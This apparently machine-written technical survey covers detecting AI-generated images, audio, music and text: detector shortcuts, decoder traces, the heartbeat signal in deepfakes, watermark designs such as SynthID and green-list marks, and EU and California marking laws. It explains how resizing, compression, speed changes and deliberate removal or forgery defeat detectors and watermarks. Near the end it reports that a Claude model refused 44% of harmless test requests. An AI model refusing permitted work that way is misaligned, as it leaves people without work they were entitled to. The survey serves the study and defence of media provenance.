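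Visible flaws are useful evidence that a picture was generated. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only to find flaws, then fitted a simple classifier to the features it had learned. The classifier separated real from generated pictures with 82.1% accuracy. A network trained directly on that task reached 89.3%, and one trained on both tasks reached 89.1%. They also penalised detectors when their attention differed from the annotators' outlines, which raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.1% on one outside dataset but changed it by no more than 0.2 points on two others. Pushing detectors towards evidence that people can check therefore did not appreciably reduce accuracy in these tests, but it did little to improve it.

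A written explanation doesn't establish which evidence a detector used. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents FOX, a system that fixes its verdict before a separate language model explains it. The language model is given the verdict and signals derived from the detector, and it writes up evidence supporting the verdict. This order protects the detector's accuracy, but if the verdict is wrong, the language model will still write a justification for it.

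### Silence, speech sounds and frequency bands

Researchers have tested audio detectors by removing a cue and measuring how much worse they perform. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors built on the same speech network, with equal error rates (EERs) of 4.1%, 5.3% and 4.0%. The EER is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives an EER of 50%.

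For each recording, the researchers estimated how much every 20-millisecond frame moved a detector's score, compared with average genuine speech. Three of the researchers then examined the most influential moments in 100 recordings. For the detector AASIST, these moments were often in silence and background noise, and unusually clean silence counted as a sign of a fake. For CA-MHFA, they were in single speech sounds such as "s", and for SLS, they were often at the ends of words. Natural breathing was one of the few cues that often moved all three detectors towards "genuine".

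To check these findings, the team replaced most of the information in silent frames with an average taken from genuine silence. AASIST accepted 99.99% of the fakes at its original cut-off, but its EER rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Assuming the scores form two bell curves of equal width, d′ fell from about 3.5 to 3.3. Masking the silence shifted nearly all the scores towards "genuine", but the detector could still separate the two classes with a new cut-off. Silence therefore strongly influenced AASIST's scores but was far from the only evidence it used.

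Another check fitted Staněk and colleagues' account less well. Smoothing over the loudest speech sounds hardly affected CA-MHFA, the detector they had linked to speech sounds, while AASIST's EER rose to 17.8%. They suggest that CA-MHFA relied on other sounds instead and that AASIST reacted to the unnatural edit. Both explanations are possible, but neither has been tested separately.

Most of the three detectors' confident mistakes involved heavily compressed files, including genuine recordings that all three flagged as fake. Annotators noted that the loudness in some of these files was flat, even in strong speech sounds. When the researchers flattened the loudness of the whole test set, by turning down the peaks and turning up everything else, the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake rose from 4–5% to 8–12%. A detector could therefore flag a real voice message as fake because of how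 the messaging app processed the audio.

Other evidence lies in narrow frequency bands. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) tested four detectors on recordings that mix speech with background sounds, where either part can be fake. They silenced one frequency band at a time. For fake backgrounds, the top band, from 7.2 to 8 kHz, mattered most to all four detectors. Without it, one detector's EER rose from 9.5% to 26.2% and another's from 8.3% to 27.2%. A traditional telephone line carries almost nothing above 3.4 kHz, so a call over one would remove this evidence.

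For fake speech, the most important frequency band depended on the network that first processes the sound. The performance of a detector built on XLS-R, a network trained on speech, dropped most when the researchers silenced everything below 0.8 kHz. The performance of one built on the speech recogniser Whisper dropped most when they silenced the highest band. Two detectors that combine Whisper's encoder with a language model became slightly better at catching fake speech without that band.

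Detectors also had higher EERs on fake speech (21% to 24%) than on fake backgrounds (8% to 13%), a gap that Ge and colleagues traced mostly to one speech generator that was missing from the training data. EERs were between 37% and 50% on that generator's speech, where 50% is equivalent to guessing, and below 10% on speech from the two sources that were in the training data.

### Shortcuts in the training data

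A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found one in an effective earlier detector. All the generated pictures in its training set measured 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the photographs were larger. During training, software cut a random piece from each picture and resized it to 256 by 256. Pieces of generated pictures were never larger than that, so the software never shrank them. But a piece covering half of a 640 by 480 photograph measures about 450 by 340, so the software had to shrink it. Shrinking leaves faint marks, which therefore appeared only in real photographs. Resizing an image could change the trained detector's answer.

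File format can do the same. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, Duan (2025) deliberately trained a detector on JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images. The detector caught every uncompressed generated image in the test, but it also flagged 73% of uncompressed photographs and missed 79% of generated images saved as JPEGs, because it had learned to recognise JPEG compression. It would have appeared excellent on a test set with the same mismatch between formats.

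Published benchmarks can contain such mismatches. *Déjà VAE* reports that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon, a widely used collection of pictures from the web, are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A rule that checks only the width would tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Most detectors resize or crop every image before analysing it, which discards the original width, and removing the mismatch lowered the tested detectors' scores by at most about four percentage points.

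Rajan and colleagues propose a fix based on where the trace comes from. Like Vesnin and colleagues, they use autoencoder copies of the training photographs as the fakes. Each photograph and its copy have the same content, size and shape, so they differ mainly in what the autoencoder changed. Making fakes this way takes about a tenth as much computation as generating pictures. The detector even learned from computer-drawn patterns that look nothing like photographs, which suggests that the difference between originals and copies matters more than what the pictures show.

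The repair can work well when the generator is familiar. *Déjà VAE* trained a detector on 5,000 photographs and their copies. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of real images, it caught 87.5% of generated images on GenImage, a standard benchmark, compared with 85.3% for a detector trained on 162,000 generated pictures. But the copies are slightly smoother than the photographs, and a detector can learn to use smoothness as a new shortcut. To prevent this, *Déjà VAE* included blurred photographs labelled as real in the training set. Without them, the detector's false positive rate on slightly blurred photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8%.

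Detectors can still miss many images from generators with a different autoencoder. Duan tested Rajan and colleagues' released detector on small sets of about a thousand images each. It caught 99.9% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, 39.8% from the later Stable Diffusion XL and 18.4% from Civitai, a website where people share AI art. A detector that Duan trained on Chameleon caught 85.4% of the Civitai pictures, but it also flagged 75% of works by human artists, so its higher catch rate would be of little use to a site that hosts both AI and human art.

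### A trace that belongs to one decoder

To measure how little a generated picture changes when its own autoencoder encodes and decodes it again, *Déjà VAE* uses a general-purpose vision network, which turns an image v and its copy R(v) into lists of numbers φ(v) and φ(R(v)). The score is

s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A high score means that the image hardly moved, which suggests that this decoder produced it. In one example, a picture from Stable Diffusion XL moved about three times as far under another version of the same autoencoder as under its own.

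The table gives the share of generated images that the score caught when the cut-off was set to flag 5% of real photographs. The researcher had to shrink or crop the photographs to match the generated images in size, so each entry has two figures (shrunk, then cropped).

| Generator | Its own decoder | A near-identical version |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5%, 100% | 21.0%, 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0%, 100% | 26.0%, 16.5% |
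| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0%, 94.5% | 16.0%, 42.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100%, 100% | 7.0%, 30.5% |

The study predicted that the public autoencoder for Stable Diffusion XL would catch that generator's images, but it caught only 7%. The researcher then found that the official release contains two versions of the autoencoder, whose weights differ by at most 0.042, and that the other version caught every image. The explanation that the study first tested the wrong version is convincing because the other version caught few images from other generators, but the researcher arrived at it only after the prediction failed.

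A high score alone does not identify the generator, since one unrelated autoencoder detected 81% of Stable Diffusion 2's images when the researcher used cropped photographs. For all four versions in the table, the generator's own decoder performed best of the eight tested. No decoder gave a clear result for DALL·E 3, whose decoder adds random noise and so may not reproduce its own output.

Ordinary classifiers are much worse at naming the source. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which ten teams tried to tell real images from generated ones and to name which of five generators had made each fake. On the first task, the best team had an F1 score of 0.83, which combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. That was little better than the 0.80 of a standard classifier that received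 only each picture's frequency spectrum. The best F1 score for naming the generator was 0.50.

### Resizing, recompression and web images

Web images have often been resized and compressed several times. *Déjà VAE* applied such steps to pictures from three generators, and reset the cut-off each time using photographs processed the same way. A detector that compares an image with its autoencoder copy caught 97.4% of the unprocessed pictures. Shrinking the pictures to three-quarters of their size lowered the catch rate by only 2.7 points, but also saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 brought the total drop to 19 points. Enlarging them by half lowered the rate by 24.5 points. The drop can be even larger for an older kind of detector. Duan found that JPEG compression cut one such detector's catch rate from 99.3% to 3.2%.

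SimLBR, the comparison detector in *Déjà VAE*, uses the last layer of the same vision network, which responds more to a picture's content than to fine detail. It caught 90.0% of the untouched pictures and between 87.3% and 91.8% after each kind of resizing and compression. It was less accurate than the trace detector on untouched pictures but more accurate after resizing and compression.

Processing also changes the scores of genuine photographs. If the overseer keeps the same cut-off, the detectors based on the autoencoder trace flag 15% to 19% of photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75, rather than the intended 5%. These false alarms add to the loss of sensitivity described above, and the overseer often can't reset the cut-off to correct them because they don't know how a file has been processed.

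On the web images in Chameleon, the detector that compares image and copy caught 49%, and SimLBR caught 84%. Some of this gap comes from processing. Untouched generated images usually have sides that are multiples of 64 pixels. The trace detector caught 75% of images with such dimensions, but 42% of images whose sides are not multiples of 8. Other decoders did not help much. The best of them, used without training, caught 37% of the generated images, and the version that had been perfect on Stable Diffusion XL caught 16%. The images may come from generators whose autoencoders were not in the test, or processing may have moved them too far from any decoder's output.

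Training on processed pictures recovered part of the loss in the controlled tests, but none on Chameleon. Combining the two kinds of detector by adding their standardised scores raised the catch rate from 84.0% to 87.1% on Chameleon and from 80.3% to 91.9% on pictures from nine newer generators, without causing more false alarms on blurred photographs.

Detectors built on general vision networks currently seem the best choice for unfamiliar generators. FOX, for example, reached an average AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators that were not in its training data. A detector with this AUC would still catch only about two-thirds of fakes at a 1% false positive rate, assuming the scores for real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that as generators improve, they imitate the fine detail of real photographs more closely.

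### Sped-up songs and new music generators

Upsampling leaves peaks at fixed frequencies in generated music, and changing the playback speed shifts them. Nightcore remixes and many TikTok videos use sped-up songs. At 1.1 times the normal speed, a peak at 8 kHz moves to 8.8 kHz and one at 11.2 kHz moves to 12.32 kHz. A detector that looks for peaks at the original frequencies will miss both.

Dugelay and colleagues solved this problem by measuring frequency on a logarithmic scale. A 10% increase in speed multiplies each frequency f by 1.1, and log(1.1 × f) = log(1.1) + log(f), so the whole pattern of peaks shifts by the same distance and keeps its shape. Their detector slides a learned pattern along the spectrum and uses the best match as its score. The position of that match also gives the speed change, with an average error of 0.0004.

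They compared this design with the earlier peak detector on songs from Suno v5, changing the speed by random factors between 0.7 and 1.4. The table shows the share of generated songs each detector caught, calculated from the published F1 and precision.

| Detector and training songs | Normal speed | Changed speed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector, normal speed | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic detector, normal speed | 99.7% | 58% |
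| Earlier detector, changed speeds | 92% | 60% |
| Logarithmic detector, changed speeds | 99% | 98% |

Training the earlier detector on altered songs helped it detect them but made it worse on unaltered ones, whereas the logarithmic detector worked on both. Songs whose pitch was shifted without changing their duration were harder to detect. The logarithmic detector's AUC was still 0.96, but it caught only about 16% of these songs because most scores fell below its cut-off. Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation or file compression. The detector must also learn each new generator's peaks from examples.

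In *Beyond Artifacts*, Han, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that would carry over to new generators. Their detector, SOFIA, uses five existing audio networks to represent the singing, the audio effects, and the overall musical structure, such as rhythm and harmony. Another small network sets the weight of each of the five for each song. They trained SOFIA on songs from generators no newer than Suno v3.5 and tested it on eight recent ones, including Suno v5.5. Its F1 was 97.2%, compared with 78.7% for the best earlier detector in the test. A version with only the audio-effect features scored 28.2%, so not every musical feature carried over.

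SOFIA's accuracy across the recent generators ranged from 83.2% on Suno v5 to 100% on the open-source ACE-Step 1.0. Its F1 was 95.9% on songs with a changed tempo, 89.4% on songs with added noise and 87.1% on songs with shifted pitch. After further training on just five songs from a new generator, its F1 on that generator was at least 96% in all six cases that Han and colleagues tried.

The paper calls these features "music-intrinsic", but the networks that extract them receive the whole sound, including any traces from a decoder. The published tests don't separate the effect of musical features from the effect of these traces. Future tests could do so by passing human recordings through a generator's autoencoder, which adds the decoder's traces without changing the composition or performance. If SOFIA depends on musical features, it should still classify these recordings as human.

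### Genuine recordings and photographs that acquire traces

Detectors that depend on decoder traces fail this kind of test. In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) passed human performances through EnCodec, an audio autoencoder originally designed to compress sound files. Their detector, which was 99.97% accurate on its own test set, gave these performances scores near 1, meaning "AI". Its training examples of AI music were human songs that had been through EnCodec. Near-perfect accuracy on such a test measures how well a detector recognises the decoder, not how well it identifies who composed or played the music.

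The same team then mixed processed and unprocessed instruments in one song. The detector's typical score stayed near 0.05 when the processed parts supplied less than half of the sound energy, and rose to about 0.97 when they supplied more than 90%. Processed drums and guitar raised the score much more than processed bass and vocals did, so a song with a synthetic voice over a human band might pass as human. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues trained a network to estimate the processed share directly, with an average error of 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1.

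Photographs show the same effect. *Déjà VAE* ran several detectors on 1,000 real photographs and on autoencoder copies that showed the same scenes. Detectors trained on generated images flagged 15% to 25% of the copies, and a detector trained on such copies flagged 98%. All the detectors flagged only 4% to 5% of the originals.

This matters more as neural networks do more of the ordinary processing of media. JPEG AI, a recent image compression standard, uses a learned encoder and decoder, and many phones use neural networks to remove noise or sharpen distant objects. Pictures processed this way may acquire traces like those a generator leaves. The results for Stable Diffusion show that even two versions of one decoder can leave different traces, so how often current detectors would flag these pictures depends on the particular networks. A flag based on such a trace is evidence that a certain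 kind of network processed the file, but other evidence is needed to show that the scene is invented.

### The heartbeat in face videos

For several years, a faint pulse in a face video seemed to be a reliable sign of real footage. Each heartbeat briefly brings more blood into the skin, which absorbs slightly more light, especially green. The change is too small for people to see, but software can recover it by averaging over many pixels. Suppose the pulse changes each pixel by 0.2 brightness levels and the camera adds random noise of 2 levels. Averaging 10,000 skin pixels reduces the noise to 0.02 levels, a tenth of the pulse.

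Deepfake developers had no reason to reproduce a signal viewers can't see, so researchers built detectors that looked for it. One of the best known is FakeCatcher, which Ciftci, Demir and Yin introduced around 2020. Intel later promoted it as a real-time detector with 96% accuracy.

*High-Quality Deepfakes Have a Heart!* (Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues, 2025) found realistic heartbeats in recent deepfakes. These videos replace the face of a person in a real recording, called the driving video, and copy that person's expressions and movements frame by frame. The researchers filmed people while recording their heart activity and used the films as driving videos. The pulse in the resulting deepfakes matched that of the person in the driving video. As the models became better at copying small changes in the face, they also copied the slight changes in skin colour caused by the pulse, without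 anyone having to design this in.

A detector that only checks for a plausible pulse can therefore accept these deepfakes as real. The finding applies to videos made from real footage, and a face generated from a text prompt has no driving video to supply a pulse. Seibold and colleagues suggest checking how blood flow varies across the face, because current deepfakes may copy the overall rhythm but not the local pattern.

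## Can developers add an invisible mark on purpose?

Detector builders never controlled the pulse, so they could not stop deepfakes from copying it. A developer can instead add a watermark, a signal deliberately placed in an output for a matching detector to recognise.

The designer of a watermark chooses the signal, so they can look for one that people will miss and that will survive ordinary processing. The pattern usually depends on a secret key, or on a trained network that the developer keeps private, which makes it hard for outsiders to read. The designer can also set the false positive rate, by calculation or by testing the detector on many unmarked files. But a watermark only links a file to one company's systems, whereas the detectors in earlier sections estimate whether any AI system produced it.

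### An encoder and a decoder for images

Google has used SynthID-Image to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe its two neural networks, which are separate from the image generator. The encoder f takes a finished picture x and returns a nearly identical one, f(x). The decoder g scores how likely a picture is to carry the mark. In training, the two networks together minimise

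average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, first on marked pictures and then on unmarked ones. The symbol τ is a random edit, such as a crop or a change of colour. The function d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Because the edit happens before the picture reaches the decoder, a mark that cropping destroys does not reduce the penalty.

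No formula for d matches human vision perfectly, so Google also tested the marks on people. Team members compared each marked picture with its original and tried to pick out the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, since guessing would give 50%. Outside raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time, which is closer to how people normally see images. The team called a mark invisible if raters did not report flaws significantly more often in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. Simple logos and nearly uniform pictures were hard to mark invisibly because they have little texture to hide a mark, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of them unmarked.

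To set the cut-off, the developer runs the decoder on n unmarked pictures and compares each new picture with them:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. Flagging only pictures with p of 0.001 or less keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, if new pictures resemble the unmarked set. A platform that checks 100 million unmarked pictures could flag 100,000 of them by mistake, so large services need lower rates.

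### Hiding a mark under music

An audio watermark can use the same kind of hearing model as an MP3 encoder. A classic design works as follows.

1. Software divides the recording into short frames and computes the masking threshold of each, the level below which the music should hide an added sound.
2. It uses the key to generate a long sequence of +1s and −1s that looks random.
3. It adjusts the strength of this sequence in each frequency band to stay below the threshold, then adds it to the music. The mark can be fairly strong under a drum stroke but must be almost silent in a pause.
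4. The detector generates the same sequence from the key, multiplies it by the recording sample by sample and adds up the products. The music is unrelated to the sequence, so its products mostly cancel out, while those from the mark accumulate.

Suppose the mark has a tenth of the music's amplitude. If successive samples of the music were independent, the total after N samples would be about 0.1 × √N standard deviations above zero. That is 2 standard deviations after 400 samples and 10 after 10,000, which is less than a quarter of a second of CD-quality sound. Real music has long, regular patterns, so practical detectors filter the music first and need more samples.

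### Counting green words

Every letter of a text is visible, so a text watermark has to be a pattern that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple method. Before the model picks each token, software uses the secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds relative to any red token by e^δ.

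With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the correct next word has a probability of 99.9% and is red, the model will still pick it more than 99% of the time. The mark therefore builds up mostly where several next words are plausible. The lists change with the context, so the method doesn't favour any word throughout the text.

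Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, without running the language model. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, the test for a text of T tokens is

z = (number of green tokens − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1, so z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2. This text would count as marked under a cut-off of z > 4, which has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

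This rate is approximate because it comes from a bell curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that an exact test, based on the binomial distribution, is valid only if the software colours each token independently, rather than making exactly half the vocabulary green. For 130 green tokens out of 200, the exact test gives a chance of about 1 in 75,000, compared with about 1 in 90,000 from the bell curve.

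A person who writes without the key picks green tokens about half the time, in any language or style. The watermark test therefore avoids a major weakness of trained text detectors, which can wrongly flag far more human writing in some languages than in others. Repeated phrases can still cause false positives if the detector counts every repeat, because the same words in the same context always get the same colours.

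Short texts give weak evidence. If 65% of tokens are green in a 50-token text, as in the example, z is only 2.1, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score that high.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, which picks each token through a knockout tournament. A three-round tournament works as follows.

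1. Software draws eight candidates at random according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times.
2. It uses the key and the last few tokens to give each distinct candidate a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin flip settles ties. The last one left becomes the next token.

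The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

This can leave a mark without changing how often each word appears. Suppose that in a single round, the model gives "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%. Both candidates are "overcast" 49% of the time and "grey" 9% of the time, and the other 42% of pairs are mixed. Each word wins half of the mixed pairs over many contexts, so "overcast" wins 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as its original probability. But the winner of a mixed pair has the higher of two random scores, which averages 0.75, so the winner's average score over all pairs is 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.605. If the model were 99% sure of one word, the average would be only 0.505.

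This balance holds only across many contexts, because in any one context the key makes particular words more likely. SynthID-Text leaves a context unmarked when it occurs again, to avoid boosting the same words each time. It also has a "distorting" mode, which gives up some quality for a stronger mark.

Google tested the non-distorting mode in its Gemini chatbot by giving some users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. The test covered about 20 million responses, according to Nature Asia. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and that people who compared answers side by side in a separate study saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that users don't notice the mark, but ratings would probably not reveal a small rise in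 errors that users can't spot.

The question of whether watermarks harm writing became public when Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes critics who argued that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The critics' argument doesn't hold in general, because the watermark in the single-round example leaves the probabilities unchanged. Other watermarks do change them, and some studies have found that these reduce performance on later tasks.

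### Invisibility, payload and robustness

A watermark can also carry a message, called its payload, such as a code that identifies the generator that made the picture. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between payload, invisibility and robustness (how well the mark survives editing). A stronger mark can carry a longer message and survive more editing, but people are more likely to see it.

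In the green-list example, a larger payload is harder to read correctly. Suppose a developer splits the 200 tokens into ten groups of 20 and encodes one bit in each by favouring green tokens for a 1 and red tokens for a 0. If 65% of tokens in each group have the favoured colour, a detector that goes by the majority colour gets each bit wrong about 9% of the time. It recovers all ten bits correctly in only about 40% of texts, although it could use the same 200 tokens to answer a single yes-or-no question almost perfectly.

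Robustness conflicts with invisibility because perceptual coding removes what people are unlikely to perceive, which is also where a designer wants to put the mark. A compressor that kept only what people can perceive would turn a marked picture and an indistinguishable original into the same file. Real compressors leave in much that people can't perceive. When an audio encoder rounds a frequency band coarsely, it adds noise near the masking threshold, but the music in that band is usually much louder than the noise and already interferes with the detector more. The mark is therefore still detectable when the detector sums over many samples, unless the encoder deletes the band altogether.

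A mark may also consist of visible changes that people wouldn't recognise as a mark, such as a slightly different texture in a lawn. A better compressor would have to keep that texture because people can see it. A text watermark consists entirely of such changes, so copying and pasting leaves it intact.

Gowal and colleagues measured how well image marks survive 30 common edits, such as crops, rotations, filters and added text. They tested SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partner companies, against published watermarks, including StegaStamp and Meta's WAM. They set each detector's cut-off to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest version of every edit. The table gives the share of marked pictures each detector caught.

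| Edit | SynthID-O | StegaStamp | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial changes | 99.98% | 25% | 84% |
| Combinations of edits | 99.96% | 50% | 96% |
| All 30 edits, random strength | 99.98% | 72% | 91% |
| All 30 edits, harshest strength | 99.72% | 67% | 83% |

Human raters found the most visible flaws in StegaStamp's pictures, yet StegaStamp did badly on spatial changes. A more visible mark therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to an edit that the design handles poorly. In these tests, Google evaluated its own product, SynthID-O, on edits that it selected and tuned during development, so SynthID-O may do worse on other edits.

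SynthID-O's mark carries a 136-bit payload, which is harder to read after edits than the mark is to detect. Under the harshest combinations of edits, the decoder detected 98% of the marks but read only about 89% of the bits correctly, an average of 14 wrong bits per picture. Developers can correct such errors by repeating information within the payload, but this leaves less room for the message.

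These results cover ordinary handling, but a determined person can remove a watermark. Someone could also forge a mark to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Google has explored keeping a compact record of each generated image, so a checker can require both a valid mark and a matching record.

### Marking laws in the European Union and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI-generated audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

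The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to meet this duty. Companies that sign it generally commit to marking images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata can hold more information, but many programs strip it when they convert or save a file. Plain text can't carry metadata, so for texts longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) the code requires only a watermark. Signing is voluntary, and a company can comply with the law in other ways. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, and the European Commission lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

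Under the code, detectors that look for accidental traces are optional. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code treats them as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty, and the state amended it on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) summarises the changes. The Act now covers every publicly accessible generative AI system in the state, not just those with more than a million monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio as far as is technically feasible, although text is exempt.

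The disclosure must be extremely difficult to remove and must give the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A 136-bit payload could hold only about 17 characters of ordinary text, too few for these details, but the law lets the disclosure link to a permanent web page that contains them instead. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking the disclosure.

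### What a missing mark shows

Even with these laws, a file without a detectable mark may still be AI-generated. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several possible reasons, including heavy editing, a very short passage or a model that did not support marking when it wrote the text. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings for picking words. Many models that people run on their own computers never add a mark. The EU duty applies to providers of AI systems, and companies that release only a model can follow the code voluntarily. California will partly close this gap on 1 January 2027, when it bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering generative systems that leave out the required disclosures.

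The fewer AI outputs carry a mark, the less an overseer can conclude from not finding one. Suppose half of a set of essays are AI-written, models that add a mark wrote 60% of those, and the detector catches 90% of marked text. The detector will then find no mark in about 46% of the AI essays and nearly all the human ones. Finding no mark lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written from 50% to about 32%. If models that add a mark wrote only 10% of the AI essays, the chance falls only to 48%. People who want to hide their use of AI also have a reason to choose models that don't add a mark.

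Each company's detector recognises only that company's marks, so a thorough check may require many detectors. If twenty detectors each had an independent false positive rate of 0.1%, together they would flag about 2% of unmarked files. A correct detection also doesn't establish who wrote a text. Claude's translation of a human essay carries the mark because Claude chose every word, but a human essay that Claude only proofread may contain too few of Claude's words for a mark to show.

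Outsiders without the key can't reliably check whether a model adds a mark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect one in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The model had to copy a phrase containing a number and then choose one of four words. Under SynthID-Text, changing the number should shift the choice. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a mark. Experiments on an open model suggested one possible reason. If the software treats the number in the prompt as a context it has already used, it leaves the next word unmarked, and that is the word being tested.

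A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable and almost none in two Claude models that were then listed as unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the number, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. One of those two Claude models showed a similar shift after Anthropic began marking it, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. However, an unmarked open model also shifted by about as much. A direct test requires Anthropic's detector, which in early December 2026 was available only to selected groups, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

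## What happens when an invisible feature becomes a training target?

Unlike a watermark, which a company keeps in its outputs on purpose, an accidental trace may disappear once training penalizes it. Suppose a faint grid appears in 60% of one generator's pictures and in 1% of photographs. Finding the grid is then strong evidence that a picture came from the generator rather than a camera, because the grid is 60 times as common in the generator's pictures. If the developer adds a training penalty for the grid, the generator can lower the penalty by producing fewer grids, even though its pictures remain just as artificial. Once only 1% of them contain the grid, finding it no longer helps an overseer distinguish them from photographs.

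### The best possible discriminator

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the clearest case, because the training signal in a GAN comes from a detector. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator G turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that a picture x is real. The two networks train against each other on the objective

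min over G, max over D, of: E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

where the first average is over real pictures and the second over generated ones. Let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probabilities that a real and a generated picture, respectively, look exactly like x. With the generator held fixed, x contributes

p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_gen(x) × log(1 − D(x))

to the total. This is largest where its slope is zero, which means p_data(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)). The best possible discriminator is therefore

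D*(x) = p_data(x) ÷ (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If the grid is the only difference between the two kinds of picture, D* is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.60), or about 0.02, for a picture with the grid, and 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.40), or about 0.71, for a picture without it. Training moves the generator towards pictures with higher D*, so the grid becomes rarer. When p_gen equals p_data, D* is 1/2 for every picture, so even a perfect detector can only guess.

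Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the only optimum is for the generator's distribution to match that of the real data. When the discriminator is optimal, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. But the proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real GANs meet neither condition, so their outputs may still contain traces that distinguish them from real data.

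### What a real discriminator enforces

A real discriminator can only penalise differences in the features it computes. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, worked out what this means for a simple discriminator that takes weighted sums of a fixed list of features ψ. At the optimum, the generator satisfies

E_data[ψ(x)] = E_gen[ψ(x)]

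and nothing more. The average of each feature has to match, but everything else about the pictures is free to differ.

For example, suppose the only feature is the strength of the finest detail in a picture. Half of all photographs score 2 and the other half score 6, so the average is 4. If a generator's pictures all score 4, they match the average and this discriminator doesn't penalise them. A detector that looks at individual scores could perfectly separate the generated pictures from the photographs. A neural network discriminator adjusts its features as it trains, so it makes the generator match the averages of many more features, but only features the discriminator can compute.

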